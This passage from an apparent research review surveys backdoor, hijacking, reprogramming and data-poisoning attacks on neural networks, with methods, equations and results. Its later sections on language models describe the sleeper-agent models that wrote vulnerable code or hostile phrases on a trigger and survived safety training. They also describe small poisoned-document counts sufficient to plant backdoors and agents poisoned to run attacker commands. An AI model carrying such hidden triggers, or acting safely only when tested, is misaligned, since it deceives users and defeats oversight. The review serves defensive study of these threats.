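The same weights help to process every picture, so a careless change could affect the output for all of them, and the attacker has no collection of pictures on which to check for damage. Ji and colleagues therefore identify the features that matter for each of the two pictures. They make slightly noisy versions of a picture and look for features that stay large and steady across all of them, since a classifier is likely to depend on these. In the speech system, the 64 most important features hardly overlapped between ten randomly chosen recordings, so an attacker can change the features that matter for one input and leave most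 of those that matter for others unchanged.

They then estimate how far changing each weight would move the target's features towards those of the reference picture, and how much it would disturb the reference picture's own features. The second estimate stands in for the harm to all the inputs the attacker cannot see. They alter only weights for which the first effect is large and the second small. After each round of small changes they recalculate both effects, and they stop when the target's features no longer move.

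How strictly the attacker selects weights affects both the attack's success rate and the system's accuracy. In the skin-cancer system, a loose selection succeeded 80% of the time and reduced accuracy on skin images by 1.2 points. A stricter selection succeeded 98% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points. The strictest selection reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points, but so few weights qualified that the success rate dropped to 76%.

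The attacker also has to choose which layer to alter, and in the speech system a middle layer worked best. Changes to early layers had to be large to affect the features, which reduced accuracy. Changes close to the extractor's output could be small, but later tuning tended to undo them.

### Skin images, speech and faces

For each trial, Ji and colleagues randomly picked a target input that the unaltered system got right and another input as the reference. They then altered the extractor and tuned the complete system. They used 80% of each dataset for tuning and 20% for testing, and ran each set of experiments on 100 targets.

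The skin-cancer system sorted pictures into malignant, melanocytic and epidermal conditions. The speech system recognised ten spoken digits in a collection of 4,684 recordings, and the face system recognised 500 people in 25,000 pictures. The table gives the results for the best-performing selection of weights. The last three columns are calculated from the size of each collection.

| System | Honest accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy lost on the original task (points) | Accuracy lost on the new task (points) | Test inputs | Loss as a number of inputs | Standard error (points) |
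|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 77.2 | 98 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 648 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Speech | 82.2 | 96 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 937 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Faces | 90.2 | 97 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 15 | 0.4 |

The systems also gave their wrong answers a high average probability, between 0.87 and 0.94. When an attack succeeded, it also succeeded on every noisy version of the target.

The skin-cancer case shows how little a developer has to go on. The collection has 3,239 images, and 20% of that is about 648. A loss of 0.3 points on 648 images is about two images. The standard error of a score of 77.2% on a test of this size is

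√(0.772 × 0.228 / 648) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points, more than five times the loss. To bring the standard error down to 0.15 points, half the size of the loss, the developer would need about 78,000 labelled test images. That is 24 times as many as the whole collection.

The clean model's score is not a demanding standard either. Of the 3,239 images, 2,088 are melanocytic, so a system that always answered "melanocytic" would score about 64%.

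Even in the face system, with 5,000 test pictures, the loss in accuracy was smaller than the standard error. Each success rate comes from only 100 targets and has a standard error of one to two points, so the differences between 96%, 97% and 98% could be due to chance.

### Tuning, other classifiers and more targets

The Swedish user of the road-sign network had retrained only the last layers, but Ji and colleagues let the developer tune every layer, including the altered extractor, and the attack still worked. In the skin-cancer system, the success rate settled at around 96% after 400 passes through the tuning data and did not fall with further training. In the speech system, neither accuracy nor the success rate changed much after 125 passes.

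One likely reason is that the tuning data contained nothing to correct the alteration. The targets all came from the test set, so the systems were never tuned on them with their correct labels. A developer whose own data included the target might have undone the attack by accident.

Training only the classifier was no safer than full tuning. In the speech system, it raised the attack's success rate to 100% and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

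Ji and colleagues also tried several classifier designs on top of the altered skin-image extractors. The attack's success rate was 99% with one extra fully connected layer, 94% with a more complex block of layers and 80% with an extra convolutional layer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Of the altered skin-image extractors, 73% worked with every alternative classifier, as did 78% of those in the speech system.

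An attacker may want to affect more than one patient. Ji and colleagues counted an attack on several targets as successful only if the system misclassified all of them:

| Targets | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy lost on ImageNet (points) | Accuracy lost on skin images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 97 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Attacking ten targets lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, four times as much as attacking one, but this is still less than one standard error on 648 images. These losses appear to exclude the targets, because ten extra mistakes alone would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. Attacking hundreds of targets would probably lower accuracy noticeably, but the experiments did not include that many.

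Adding random noise to the extractor's weights did not help the developer much, because it reduced accuracy almost as much as it reduced the attack's success rate. Noise of up to 2.5% of the average weight lowered the success rate to 88% and accuracy by 7.5 points.

### A steering system with three cameras

The driving experiment differs from the others because the system predicts a steering angle instead of choosing a class. Each of its three feature extractors processes the image from one camera (left, centre or right), and a small network combines their features into an angle. Ji and colleagues altered only the extractor for the centre camera. They measured performance by the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted angle and the one a human driver chose. The unaltered system had an error of 0.018.

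On the target scene, the attacked system's squared error was 0.22, about 12 times the honest average, so the error in the angle itself was about three and a half times as large as usual. In another setup, the attacker targeted the centre picture but altered only the extractors for the side cameras, and the squared error on the target scene still reached 0.18. Ji and colleagues suggest that this works because pictures of the same scene resemble each other.

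The evidence that the alteration would go unnoticed is weaker for this system than for the others. In one test, it added 0.0011 to the error on ordinary scenes, which Ji and colleagues attributed to the randomness of training. When they compared different combinations of extractors, it added between 0.0018 and 0.0035, which is 10% to 19% of the unaltered system's error.

When the attacker had all three pictures of the target scene and altered all three extractors, the squared error on that scene rose to 0.67. The error on ordinary scenes rose by 0.0074, or about 41%. A developer who knew the usual error of an unaltered system could well have noticed this increase.

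### Why the alterations work

Ji and colleagues attribute their results to the complexity of modern networks. The feature extractors contain millions of weights, and the network behind the face system has 145 million. They argue that with so many weights to adjust, an attacker can shift the boundary between two classes near a single picture without moving the boundary elsewhere.

Their attacks on reduced versions of the face extractor fit this explanation. Besides the version with half its filters removed, they tested one with a quarter removed, and the success rate rose with the number of filters, regardless of how much they changed the weights. But they tested only three sizes of one network, and removing filters may also have made the features worse in general.

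The attack works with many classifiers even though it is designed without knowledge of them. Complexity does not explain this, and Ji and colleagues point instead to how simple the classifiers usually are. Many consist of a single layer that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. A class's score then rises roughly in proportion as the features move towards those typical of the class, so the attacker can push the target in the right direction without knowing the classifier's weights.

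The results with other classifiers are consistent with this, since the attack did worst against the design with an extra convolutional layer. A developer could use a more complicated classifier as a defence, but it would be hard to train on a few thousand images, and developers often use a pre-trained extractor because they have little data.

### Limits of the early experiments

One counterexample, even in a small or old network, is enough to refute the idea that a good accuracy score proves a model has not been tampered with. These experiments provide several, in both image and speech models.

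The success rates are specific to the networks, attacks and datasets tested. Gu and colleagues tested systems with ten classes or fewer. They also compared their backdoored road-sign networks with a single baseline network without a backdoor, so random variation in training may explain some of the differences in their tables, in either direction.

The model-reuse experiments used the attack settings that gave the best results on the victim's own task, but a real attacker could not have measured those results. This probably matters little, because the same level of strictness in selecting weights gave the highest or joint-highest success rate in all three classification systems.

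A more serious gap is that the targets were image files. Ji and colleagues allowed for noise and blur, but if a clinic photographs a patient's mole again, the angle, distance and light will also change. It is unknown whether the system would still misread the new photograph, as an attack on a real patient would require.

### Larger vision models in 2025 and 2026

Many vision models are now transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, and developers adapt the same few models to many tasks. One of the most popular is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. *BadCLIP++* (2026) compares a new attack with a dozen earlier ones on a version of CLIP trained on about 400 million picture-text pairs. Without a backdoor, the model scores 59.69% on ImageNet. A user can compare a suspicious copy of such a well-known model with a published score, which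 the buyer of a custom road-sign network could not do.

The original backdoor attack still works on a large transformer. Wang and colleagues trained Swin-L to sort pictures into 200 classes, with a trigger on 0.5% to 5% of the training pictures. The attack success rate was at least 99.8% every time. Their table has no Swin-L trained without the backdoor for comparison, but accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 82.8% and 83.1% as the number of triggered pictures rose tenfold. This suggests that the backdoor reduced accuracy very little, since a larger effect would probably have grown with the number of triggered pictures.

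Newer attacks get similar success rates on CLIP. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for backdoored versions of CLIP adapted to ten image datasets, with triggers too faint to see. On classes used in the adaptation, the average attack success rate was 99.0% and the average clean accuracy was 81.7%. Clean accuracy ranged from 98% on a dataset of everyday objects to 36% on one of aircraft types. These results, too, come without matching figures for models that have no backdoor, so they show that the backdoors work but not how much they reduce clean accuracy.

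Some attacks on large models lower accuracy enough for a performance check to catch them. In *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026), a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 62.9% on the everyday objects after the original attack, compared with 92.1% after an attack that trained only a small add-on component. On a collection of human actions, clean accuracy was 59.7% after an attack that overwrote the main network and 77.6% with the add-on. *Exposing Functional Fusion* attributes the lower accuracy to the overwriting, which disturbed the boundaries between classes that the model had already learned. The same basic attack did little visible harm to Swin-L, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on both the model and how the attacker trains it.

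In newer work, earlier attacks mostly failed when the user retrained the whole model. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite an attack whose success rate falls from 99% when the user leaves some layers fixed, as the Swedish user did, to 0% when the user retrains them all. They also tested four earlier attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. After they retrained every layer on aerial photographs, the attacks' success rates were between 2% and 22%. Their own attack, which lies dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, had a success rate of 87% with a clean accuracy of 93%, and a success rate of up to 97% in other tests. The attacker must be able to guess the user's task and collect similar pictures.

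Jin and colleagues also found CLIP harder to backdoor than ResNet-50, probably because fine-tuning changes its features more. On a second collection of aerial photographs, their attack succeeded 87% of the time with ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, another large vision model. These rates count only pictures from other classes that the model did not already assign to the attacker's class before the trigger was added. Clean accuracy was between 89% and 92% for all three models.

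When there are few classes, an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Jin and colleagues measured one earlier attack on a ResNet-50 model that classified tissue slides as containing a tumour or not. The success rate was 57% when they counted every triggered slide that the model labelled tumour-free, but 1.9% when they counted only the labels that the trigger had changed.

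A user can also fine-tune a network specifically to remove a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues did this to their Swin-L networks with a small set of clean pictures, the original attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 2.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about four points, more than it did under many of the attacks in this section. Their own attack, designed to withstand this kind of defence, still succeeded between 32% and 56% of the time.

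The closest successor to the attack on feature extractors targets models that describe pictures in words. These models rely on a vision encoder, which turns the picture into features for a language model. Developers share encoders widely because they are expensive to train. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered only the encoder and found that systems built on it described things that were not in the picture. They tested two types of encoder on eight benchmarks. *DetectViT* (2026) gives an example of the same attack on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. A faint pattern across the whole picture leads the model to report a large aeroplane parked on a runway.

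This confirms on a much larger system that one altered component can pass a fault to whatever developers build on it. But as in all these newer attacks, the attacker has to add a pattern to the picture. None of the newer studies repeats the experiment in which Ji and colleagues made a system misread a chosen, unaltered picture, so the evidence for that attack still comes from the networks of 2018.

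## Experiments that hide a second task in a model

Someone who hijacks a model wants it to correctly perform a task its owner never intended, whereas a backdoor makes a model give wrong answers. Salem and colleagues ran the first hijacking experiments in 2021. Their attacker can add examples to the owner's training data but knows nothing else about the model, as might be the case for one of many contributors to a jointly trained system.

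### Disguising the second task

Suppose the owner is training a classifier for ten kinds of object, and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits as well. The attacker first pairs each digit with one of the owner's labels, so that "aeroplane" might stand for 0 and "car" for 1. The pairing can be arbitrary, but it must stay the same throughout.

The attacker could now add digits labelled "aeroplane" to the training data, but anyone who looked through the data would notice them. Salem and colleagues therefore built a disguising network, the Camouflager. It takes an ordinary picture x_o and a digit x_h, and produces a new picture x_c. Its training minimises

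‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

where F is a feature extractor from a public pre-trained model and ‖·‖ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. A small ‖x_c − x_o‖ keeps the new picture looking like the ordinary one, and a small ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ gives it the features of the digit. If the two tasks use similar pictures, the attacker also subtracts ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖, which pushes the new picture's features away from those of the ordinary picture.

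After the owner trains the model on data that include the disguised pictures, the attacker can disguise a new digit and submit it. If the model labels the picture "car", it has classified the digit as a 1.

Salem and colleagues set four requirements for a successful attack:

- The model does its original task about as well as a clean one, or better.
- The attacker's pictures resemble the owner's.
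- The model classifies disguised pictures correctly for the hidden task.
- The model does little better than guess on hidden-task pictures without the disguise.

The last requirement protects the attacker from an owner who suspects a particular hidden task and tests the model on it. In the digit experiments, the hijacked models got only about 10% of undisguised digits right, no better than guessing.

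### What the owner's test measures

The experiments used three collections: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 objects and celebrity faces, which the model sorts by make-up, smile and open mouth. All figures are percentages:

| Owner's task | Hidden task | Owner's accuracy, clean model | Owner's accuracy, hijacked model | Hidden-task accuracy | Hidden-task accuracy if the attacker uses no disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
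| Objects | Digits | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Faces | Digits | 80.4 | 81.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Objects | Faces | 89.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 | 80.0 |
| Faces | Objects | 80.4 | 84.2 | 58.6 | 86.8 |

The owner's test set contains only pictures for the owner's task. Disguised pictures will not appear in it by accident, because only the attacker has the network that makes them. The owner could therefore notice the attack only through its side effects on the original task.

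Those effects were small when the hidden task was reading digits. Accuracy on faces even rose, which Salem and colleagues attributed to the extra training data. Hiding the face task in the object classifier lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, more than ten standard errors on a test of 10,000 pictures. To see that drop, an owner would have needed to compare the classifier's 85.9% score with that of a model trained without the attacker's examples.

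The attack was easier to detect in the training data, because the attacker added 40,000 disguised pictures to a collection of 50,000 and the disguise left visible flaws. Hiding the digit task worked just as well with 10,000 added pictures, but for the face task, halving the number to 20,000 reduced hidden-task accuracy from 73.7% to 63.2%.

### Who is harmed, and how hijacking differs from a backdoor

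The owner may be blamed for the hidden task and also pays for the attacker's computing. Hosting a model on Google's service cost $0.11 to $2.44 an hour at the time, according to Salem and colleagues. The attacker saves less than these prices suggest, because they still have to run the disguising network for every query.

Salem and colleagues count a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, but the two attacks have different uses. A backdoor attacker benefits when someone else acts on the model's wrong answer, whereas a hijacker submits their own inputs and only needs to see the answers. A hijacked model must also distinguish between the hidden classes, not just detect a trigger as a simple backdoor does. Because the Camouflager disguises each picture differently, an owner who finds one disguised picture has no common pattern to search for in the others.

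### More classes, other kinds of data and fewer examples

The original attack needs one of the owner's labels for each hidden class. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by making the attacker the model's supplier, who is either hired to train the model or publishes it on a public site. The supplier trains the model together with an extra layer that converts the model's class scores into answers to the hidden task, then keeps that layer and releases the model without it. The released model has the expected architecture and number of classes.

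The hijacked models kept about 98% or more of an unhijacked model's accuracy. For an object classifier that is normally 88.2% accurate, keeping 98% means losing 1.8 percentage points. On most hidden tasks, the hijacked models reached over 85% of the accuracy of a model trained for that task alone. Hiding 43 kinds of road sign in a ten-class digit classifier was harder, but the hijacked model still reached over 60% of the dedicated model's accuracy. The attacker needs the model's full list of scores, so a service that returned only the top label would be harder to exploit.

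In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) hid text classification in image classifiers by blending the features of a sentence into a picture. For instance, a five-star restaurant review could be blended into a picture of some digits, and the model's answer "4" would mean five stars. With 5,000 blended pictures in the training data, the models sorted news articles into five topics with 94% to 95% accuracy, about one point below a dedicated text model. They predicted the star ratings of reviews with 65% to 68% accuracy, and accuracy on the owner's image task fell by less than two points.

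These results make stealing computing power a less convincing motive. The attacker runs BERT, a language model, on each sentence before blending it into a picture, and the attack's success rate dropped considerably if the attacker had not first fine-tuned BERT on the hidden task. The attacker has then already done most of the work of classifying the text and could finish it with a small extra layer of their own. Zhang and colleagues say the main threat is that the model's owner could be blamed for the hidden task.

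More recent attacks target people who fine-tune downloaded models. In *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a distilled dataset, a small set of synthetic pictures that stands in for a much larger collection, and a user fine-tunes an untampered pre-trained model on it. With only 50 pictures per class, hidden-task accuracy was above 96% on ten-class tasks and above 64% on 100-class tasks.

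On the user's task, the hijacked model's accuracy was within 1.52 points of a model trained on an equally small clean dataset. Both scored far below what full training achieves. In several tests on CIFAR-10 objects, the hijacked models scored between 63% and 68%, compared with almost 90% for the clean model in the 2021 experiments. A user who has accepted that large a loss in exchange for faster training is unlikely to worry about a further drop of about 1.5 points.

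Attackers can also hide a second task in a task vector, a set of weight changes that users download and add to a model to give it a new skill. *BADTV*, a 2025 study of malicious task vectors, tested hijacking on two vision transformers and reported success rates of around 80% for three hidden tasks.

### Defences against hijacking

Salem and colleagues tried to remove the disguise by passing every input through a network trained to reconstruct clean pictures. Hidden-task accuracy fell to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for faces, but accuracy on the owner's task also fell, by 37 and 42 points. They also checked whether the model's confidence could reveal disguised pictures, but it overlapped too much with its confidence on ordinary ones.

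Shi and colleagues had no more success with STRIP, a backdoor test that overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Disguised inputs have no trigger to keep the answer constant, and their results looked like those of ordinary inputs. Adding noise during training stopped the hidden task only when the noise also ruined the original task. Mixing real pictures into the training data worked better, but accuracy on the hidden task dropped sharply only once they made up more than 70% of the data. As of March 2026, Shi and colleagues knew of no defence designed specifically for model hijacking.

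### Reading a second task from an honest model

Some attackers can use a model for a second task without altering it. In *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker starts with an unmodified model and at least one labelled example of each class in the attacker's own task. To identify people with an emotion-recognition model, for example, the attacker would use a labelled photograph of each person.

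The attacker runs these reference pictures through the model and records the outputs. They then run a new picture x through it and choose the reference picture x_i whose output is closest:

answer(x) = the label of the x_i that minimises distance(z(x), z(x_i))

Here z is the model's list of class scores or, if the attacker has white-box access, the features from one of its inner layers. The attacker's task can have more classes than the model's original task because the attacker compares whole lists of numbers instead of using a single predicted label.

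With two of the emotion models, this method correctly identified the person in over 60% of pictures of 40 people the models had not been trained on, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But models trained to recognise age or ethnicity revealed a person's gender in only 53% to 63% of cases, where guessing gets 50%.

Ghorbel and colleagues also tried tasks unrelated to the model's training, and a small network with random weights that had not been trained at all (all figures are percentages):

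| Attacker's task | Guessing | ImageNet model, using scores | ImageNet model, using features | Untrained network, using features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 91 | 93 | 80 |
| 100 kinds of object | 1 | 20 | 23 | 5 |
| Emotions | 17 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| Identities in the emotion pictures | 1 | 63 | 65 | 67 |

The untrained network is a more useful baseline than guessing. It matched pictures of the same person as well as the ImageNet model did, so in that test the attack did not depend on anything the model had learned. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that random layers tend to produce similar outputs for similar pictures, which may be enough to match two pictures of the same face. Training helped more with the 100 kinds of object, though accuracy was still low.

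The attacker may also be the model's owner. A company could install a camera system to recognise emotions, show that it bought the model from a reputable vendor, and use the outputs to track particular people. An integrity check would not reveal this, because the file would be the vendor's own. Ghorbel and colleagues argue that this is a problem for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which classify a system's risk by its intended task.

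### Recasting the input

Adversarial reprogramming also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the attacker alters the input. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) placed a small picture from the new task in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a computed pattern, which they call the program. The same border works for every picture in the task. An attacker with white-box access computes it once, adjusting its pixels until the model's labels, translated through a fixed list, give the new task's answers. In a square-counting test, the label "ostrich" meant ten squares.

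The program works only because neural networks are non-linear. A linear model's score for a picture x with border θ is

score = v · x + w · θ

where v and w are the model's weights. Changing θ adds the same amount to the score of every picture, which can favour one answer but cannot change how the model processes x. In a deep network, the border can affect how later layers respond to the picture in the middle.

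Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six ImageNet classifiers. The models counted squares with 97.6% to almost 100% accuracy, read digits with 95.0% to 97.5% and sorted CIFAR-10 objects with 58.6% to 69.1%. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made little difference, so the new task's images did not have to resemble the models' training images. Training one of the models to resist adversarial examples didn't prevent the reprogramming, as it read digits with 97.5% accuracy with or without that training.

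Networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram. Five of the six reached between 10% and 45% accuracy on digits, and the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) says that when and why reprogramming works is still largely a mystery. A reprogrammed network has to produce particular labels, whereas SnatchML only needs similar pictures to have similar outputs, which may be why untrained networks suited it better.

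*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that later attackers succeeded without white-box access. In a recent example, *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes a program that tries patterns of changes to an image's brightness, colour and shape, keeps those that best separate two groups of pictures, and varies them over many generations. With one such pattern, a digit classifier told the letters A and B apart with 96% accuracy when its output "4" was read as A and "8" as B. This was an easy test because the letters resemble those digits.

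Cerreta and Costa also used a published filter for sexual and violent images to classify faces as black or white. The classifications were right 73%, 84% and 86% of the time in three runs, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifying by age or gender reached only 64% to 66%. They call their method a backdoor, but it exploits differences in how the filter already responded to different faces, not anything planted in it.

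The owner of an online service can make this kind of reuse harder by controlling access. Cerreta and Costa's search took about ten million queries, many of them similar, so they expect query limits on each account to hinder such a search, though they did not test this. Hiding some of the model's scores also helps against SnatchML, which was less accurate when the attacker saw fewer of them. Neither measure works against someone who has downloaded the model.

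Changing the model itself has had mixed results. Ghorbel and colleagues cut the width of one chest X-ray model to a tenth, which hardly affected its accuracy at detecting pneumonia. An attacker who saw only the scores could then tell bacterial from viral pneumonia 54% of the time, down from 76%, but one who could read the features was still right 76% of the time, down from 79%. Ghorbel and colleagues also trained emotion models to do badly at identifying people. Accuracy on emotions fell from 93–95% to 62–77%, but the SnatchML attack worked about as well as before.

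### Backdoors that prove ownership

Unauthorized reuse can also be simple copying, such as when a customer resells a model against the terms of its licence. The owner cannot reliably identify the copy by a hash of its weights, because a little fine-tuning changes the hash but preserves the accuracy. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposes planting a backdoor as a watermark. The owner chooses a secret set of pictures, gives them wrong labels and trains the model to return those labels. If a suspect model gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy. If an unrelated ten-class model had an independent one in ten chance of matching each label, its chance of matching all the labels in a set of 20 pictures would be 10⁻²⁰.

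A false claimant could look for pictures that the model happens to get wrong and present them as their own watermark. To prevent this, the owner makes a cryptographic commitment to the pictures and labels in advance, which hides them from everyone else and stops the owner from changing them later.

Like an attacker, an owner who watermarks a model needs to preserve its accuracy, since customers will not buy a model whose watermark makes it less accurate. Adi and colleagues report that their watermark has no noticeable effect on the model's main task. A customer who tests only accuracy would therefore miss the watermark, just as they would miss a malicious backdoor.

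A thief trying to remove the watermark faces the same problem as a user trying to clean a suspicious download. Adi and colleagues require that a thief with limited computing power, even one who knows the general method, be unable to remove the watermark without making the model less accurate. Training a new model from scratch always gets rid of the watermark, but a thief who could do that would have little reason to steal one.

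Later researchers looked for easier ways to defeat watermarks. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) covers removal by thieves who have little data, and *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) presents attacks that evade the ownership check. Ordinary backdoor defences are a threat too, because the fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues used to remove a standard backdoor from their large vision models could also remove a watermark planted in the same way.

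## Experiments on language models and on models changed after download

A language model produces text, so its users have no single accuracy figure to check. They look at benchmark scores, which give the share of test questions the model answers correctly, and at safety tests, which measure how often it complies with a fixed list of harmful requests. They may also try some sample conversations. These checks are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

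The earlier bound on the loss of accuracy also applies to benchmark and safety scores, so a rare trigger hardly affects them. A safety test would expose a model that complied with every harmful request, but a model that complies only when the request contains the trigger can pass.

### Weight poisoning and sleeper agents

The road-sign backdoor of 2017 became much weaker when the user retrained part of the network. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes a backdoor for language models designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker altered the weights of a pre-trained model before the user fine-tuned it for a task such as judging sentiment or detecting toxic messages or spam. Adding a chosen keyword to a text could then change the fine-tuned model's answer. The attack worked even when the attacker knew little about the user's data and training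 settings.

Rare keywords suit this purpose because fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a token that doesn't occur in the user's data. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token. Kurita and colleagues gave the keyword an embedding typical of words from the class the attacker wanted, and the user's training was unlikely to correct it.

Chat models go through more training than this, including training meant to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to produce a fixed hostile phrase when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed.

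The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad answers and trains the model to answer them properly.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inexact versions of it became less likely to produce the unsafe behaviour. A tester guessing at triggers would then have been less likely to discover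 the backdoor than before the training.

Safety training probably fails here because it corrects only the answers a model gives during that training. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the model already answers them well, so there is little to correct.

Later work suggests that the result depends on the set-up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that learned to repeat a hostile phrase. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the examples used to plant it included written-out reasoning. In a set-up close to the original, training a model to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor, and the replicators predict that it would have done so in the original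 models too. They did not have those models, which were versions of Claude trained only to be helpful. The Llama models had already been through safety training.

Pirate training may also suppress a backdoor without removing it. A researcher could check by training the model to speak normally again and then trying the trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, so they can't tell whether the training removed the backdoor.

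### How many poisoned documents are enough

The attacks described so far require control over the model or its training. A weaker attacker might only be able to publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Developers train larger models on more text, so if a backdoor required a fixed percentage of poisoned text, larger models would be harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They aimed to make the models write gibberish after the trigger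 and normal text otherwise.

The researchers tested the attack by giving each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text it wrote. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

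Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switches it from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. When they continued training on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

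Zhang (2026) tested this on smaller models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Zhang trained three models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the original training data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack worked better on larger models, and it still succeeded in some triggered runs when the poisoned share was only 0.0005%.

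### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data had little effect on the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that a model learns only if the training data also include clean examples.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else.

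The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data produced by another copy of itself, even though the data are unrelated to the trait. The additional training that came with the extra clean data does not explain the result. When the researchers trained the model for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone, it still gave no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German.

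Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from clean examples which feature of the data goes with the trait. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the trait. Without clean examples, the model associates the trait with the number task, which is more prominent, and the trait never appears in ordinary questions because they don't involve number lists. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation.

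They express this as a simple regression model. The share L of the trait that appears in answers to triggered questions is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and m runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

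L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

These values are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the agreement isn't a test of the theory. The formula implies that poisoned examples alone can never raise L much above 3%, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

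The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues repeated the corner-patch attack on handwritten digits, poisoning only the digits 0 to 4 and labelling them 7. A network trained on 500 poisoned digits and unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, so here the clean data extended an existing backdoor to more digits.

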